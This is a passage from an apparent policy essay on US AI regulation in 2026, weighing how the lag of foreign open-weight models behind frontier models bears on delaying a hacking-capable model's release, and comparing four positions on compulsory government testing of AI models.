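None of these proposals is close to becoming law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by 17 September. Lau and colleagues report that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month. Anthropic's text is still a discussion draft, which the company promised to revise after safety advocates objected (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since appealed to Congress again, but *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception outside the company.

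### Foreign availability

Halden could object, as encryption companies did in the 1990s, that delaying its model is pointless if attackers can get a similar one from abroad. It could now support that objection with estimates. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best model with published weights, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI found a longer gap of six to seven months in cyber ability, which is the ability that matters in Halden's case.

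How much these gaps weaken the case for a restriction depends on how long it lasts.

| Restriction | Length | Share of a three-month lead | Share of a six-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical review | 30 days | One third | One sixth |
| FRONTIER Act provisional order | 45 days | One half | One quarter |
| Provisional order plus one final order | 135 days | One and a half times | Three quarters |
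| Secrecy-style order | One year | Four times | Twice |

If Halden's model is at the frontier in hacking, attackers probably cannot download an equivalent during a 30-day review, but they probably can by the end of a one-year order. The order would then mostly restrict Halden's honest customers. The figures therefore support a short delay and are a strong argument against an order that officials renew every year.

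Both estimates cover only models with published weights, so they leave out foreign companies that sell access to closed models. They also describe the frontier as a whole, while a particular jailbreak may reveal nothing new, as Anthropic argued about the Fable 5 jailbreak. Reviewers should therefore compare the specific dangerous task with what an attacker can already do using a downloaded model.

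The U.S. House bill is unclear on this. It counts help with a cyber weapon only if the help "is not publicly available", which might excuse Halden if a Chinese model offered the same help. But its exemption for information that people can find elsewhere does not count information from other general-purpose AI models.

Foreign availability is in one way a stronger objection to AI controls than it was to encryption controls. The NSA could tolerate a few strong encryption programs abroad because it mainly wanted to prevent mass use of strong encryption. But a single skilled group with a good hacking model could do serious damage, so even one comparable foreign model could undermine AI controls.

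The best reply is that a short delay helps defenders. If Halden's model can find flaws in a widely used program, the program's makers can use it to fix them before attackers have a model as good. With a six-month gap, they could have a month of exclusive access and five more months before a similar model became free to download. This works only if defenders get the model during the delay. Executive Order 14409 allows that through its trusted partners, but a strict secrecy order would prevent it.

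The long survival of export-grade encryption on websites suggests that defenders would not fix everything in time. A month's delay would help most with software that updates itself and much less with old equipment that nobody maintains.

### Four positions on compulsory testing

Supporters of statutory testing with a power to block models argue that a developer racing its competitors should not be the only judge of whether its product is safe. They can point out that the government has already blocked two models under laws poorly suited to the purpose. Opponents fear that officials would use the power to punish a company they disliked, as one federal judge found the Pentagon had done to Anthropic. Published criteria and quick court review would reduce that danger, but officials could still do a lot of damage in the first few weeks.

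OpenAI's blueprint proposes testing without a veto. Officials would learn what a model can do and could warn defenders, but they could not use a slow test to keep the model off the market. Khan notes that the blueprint relies on liability for severe harms to enforce its other duties but states this only as a principle. A court award after a major cyberattack might exceed what the developer could pay. The government would also keep its export powers, so a bad test result could still lead to a letter like the one Anthropic received.

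Voluntary testing can be set up faster than mandatory testing. Executive Order 14409 gave agencies 60 days to design a framework, while Congress has yet to pass a testing law. Officials can also revise a framework as models change. Developers have reasons to take part, since the government knows about threats that they cannot see. But the companies most willing to volunteer may not be the ones that most need testing. A developer with little reputation to lose could decline testing and publish its model's weights right away.

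Some opponents want no review at all. President Trump dismissed warnings about AI safety as a "hoax" in September, a few weeks before signing the accord. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described him that month as still opposed to regulation.

There are serious arguments for this position. Any review delays useful software, including tools that defenders need, and officials may not be able to measure the dangers they are guarding against. Reviews also favour large companies, because start-ups have fewer staff and less money for compliance. The encryption controls weakened products at home for a benefit that nobody outside the agencies could measure. But an administration that opposed regulation still forced two models off the market in June once it became alarmed, so without a statute developers may face improvised reviews rather than none.
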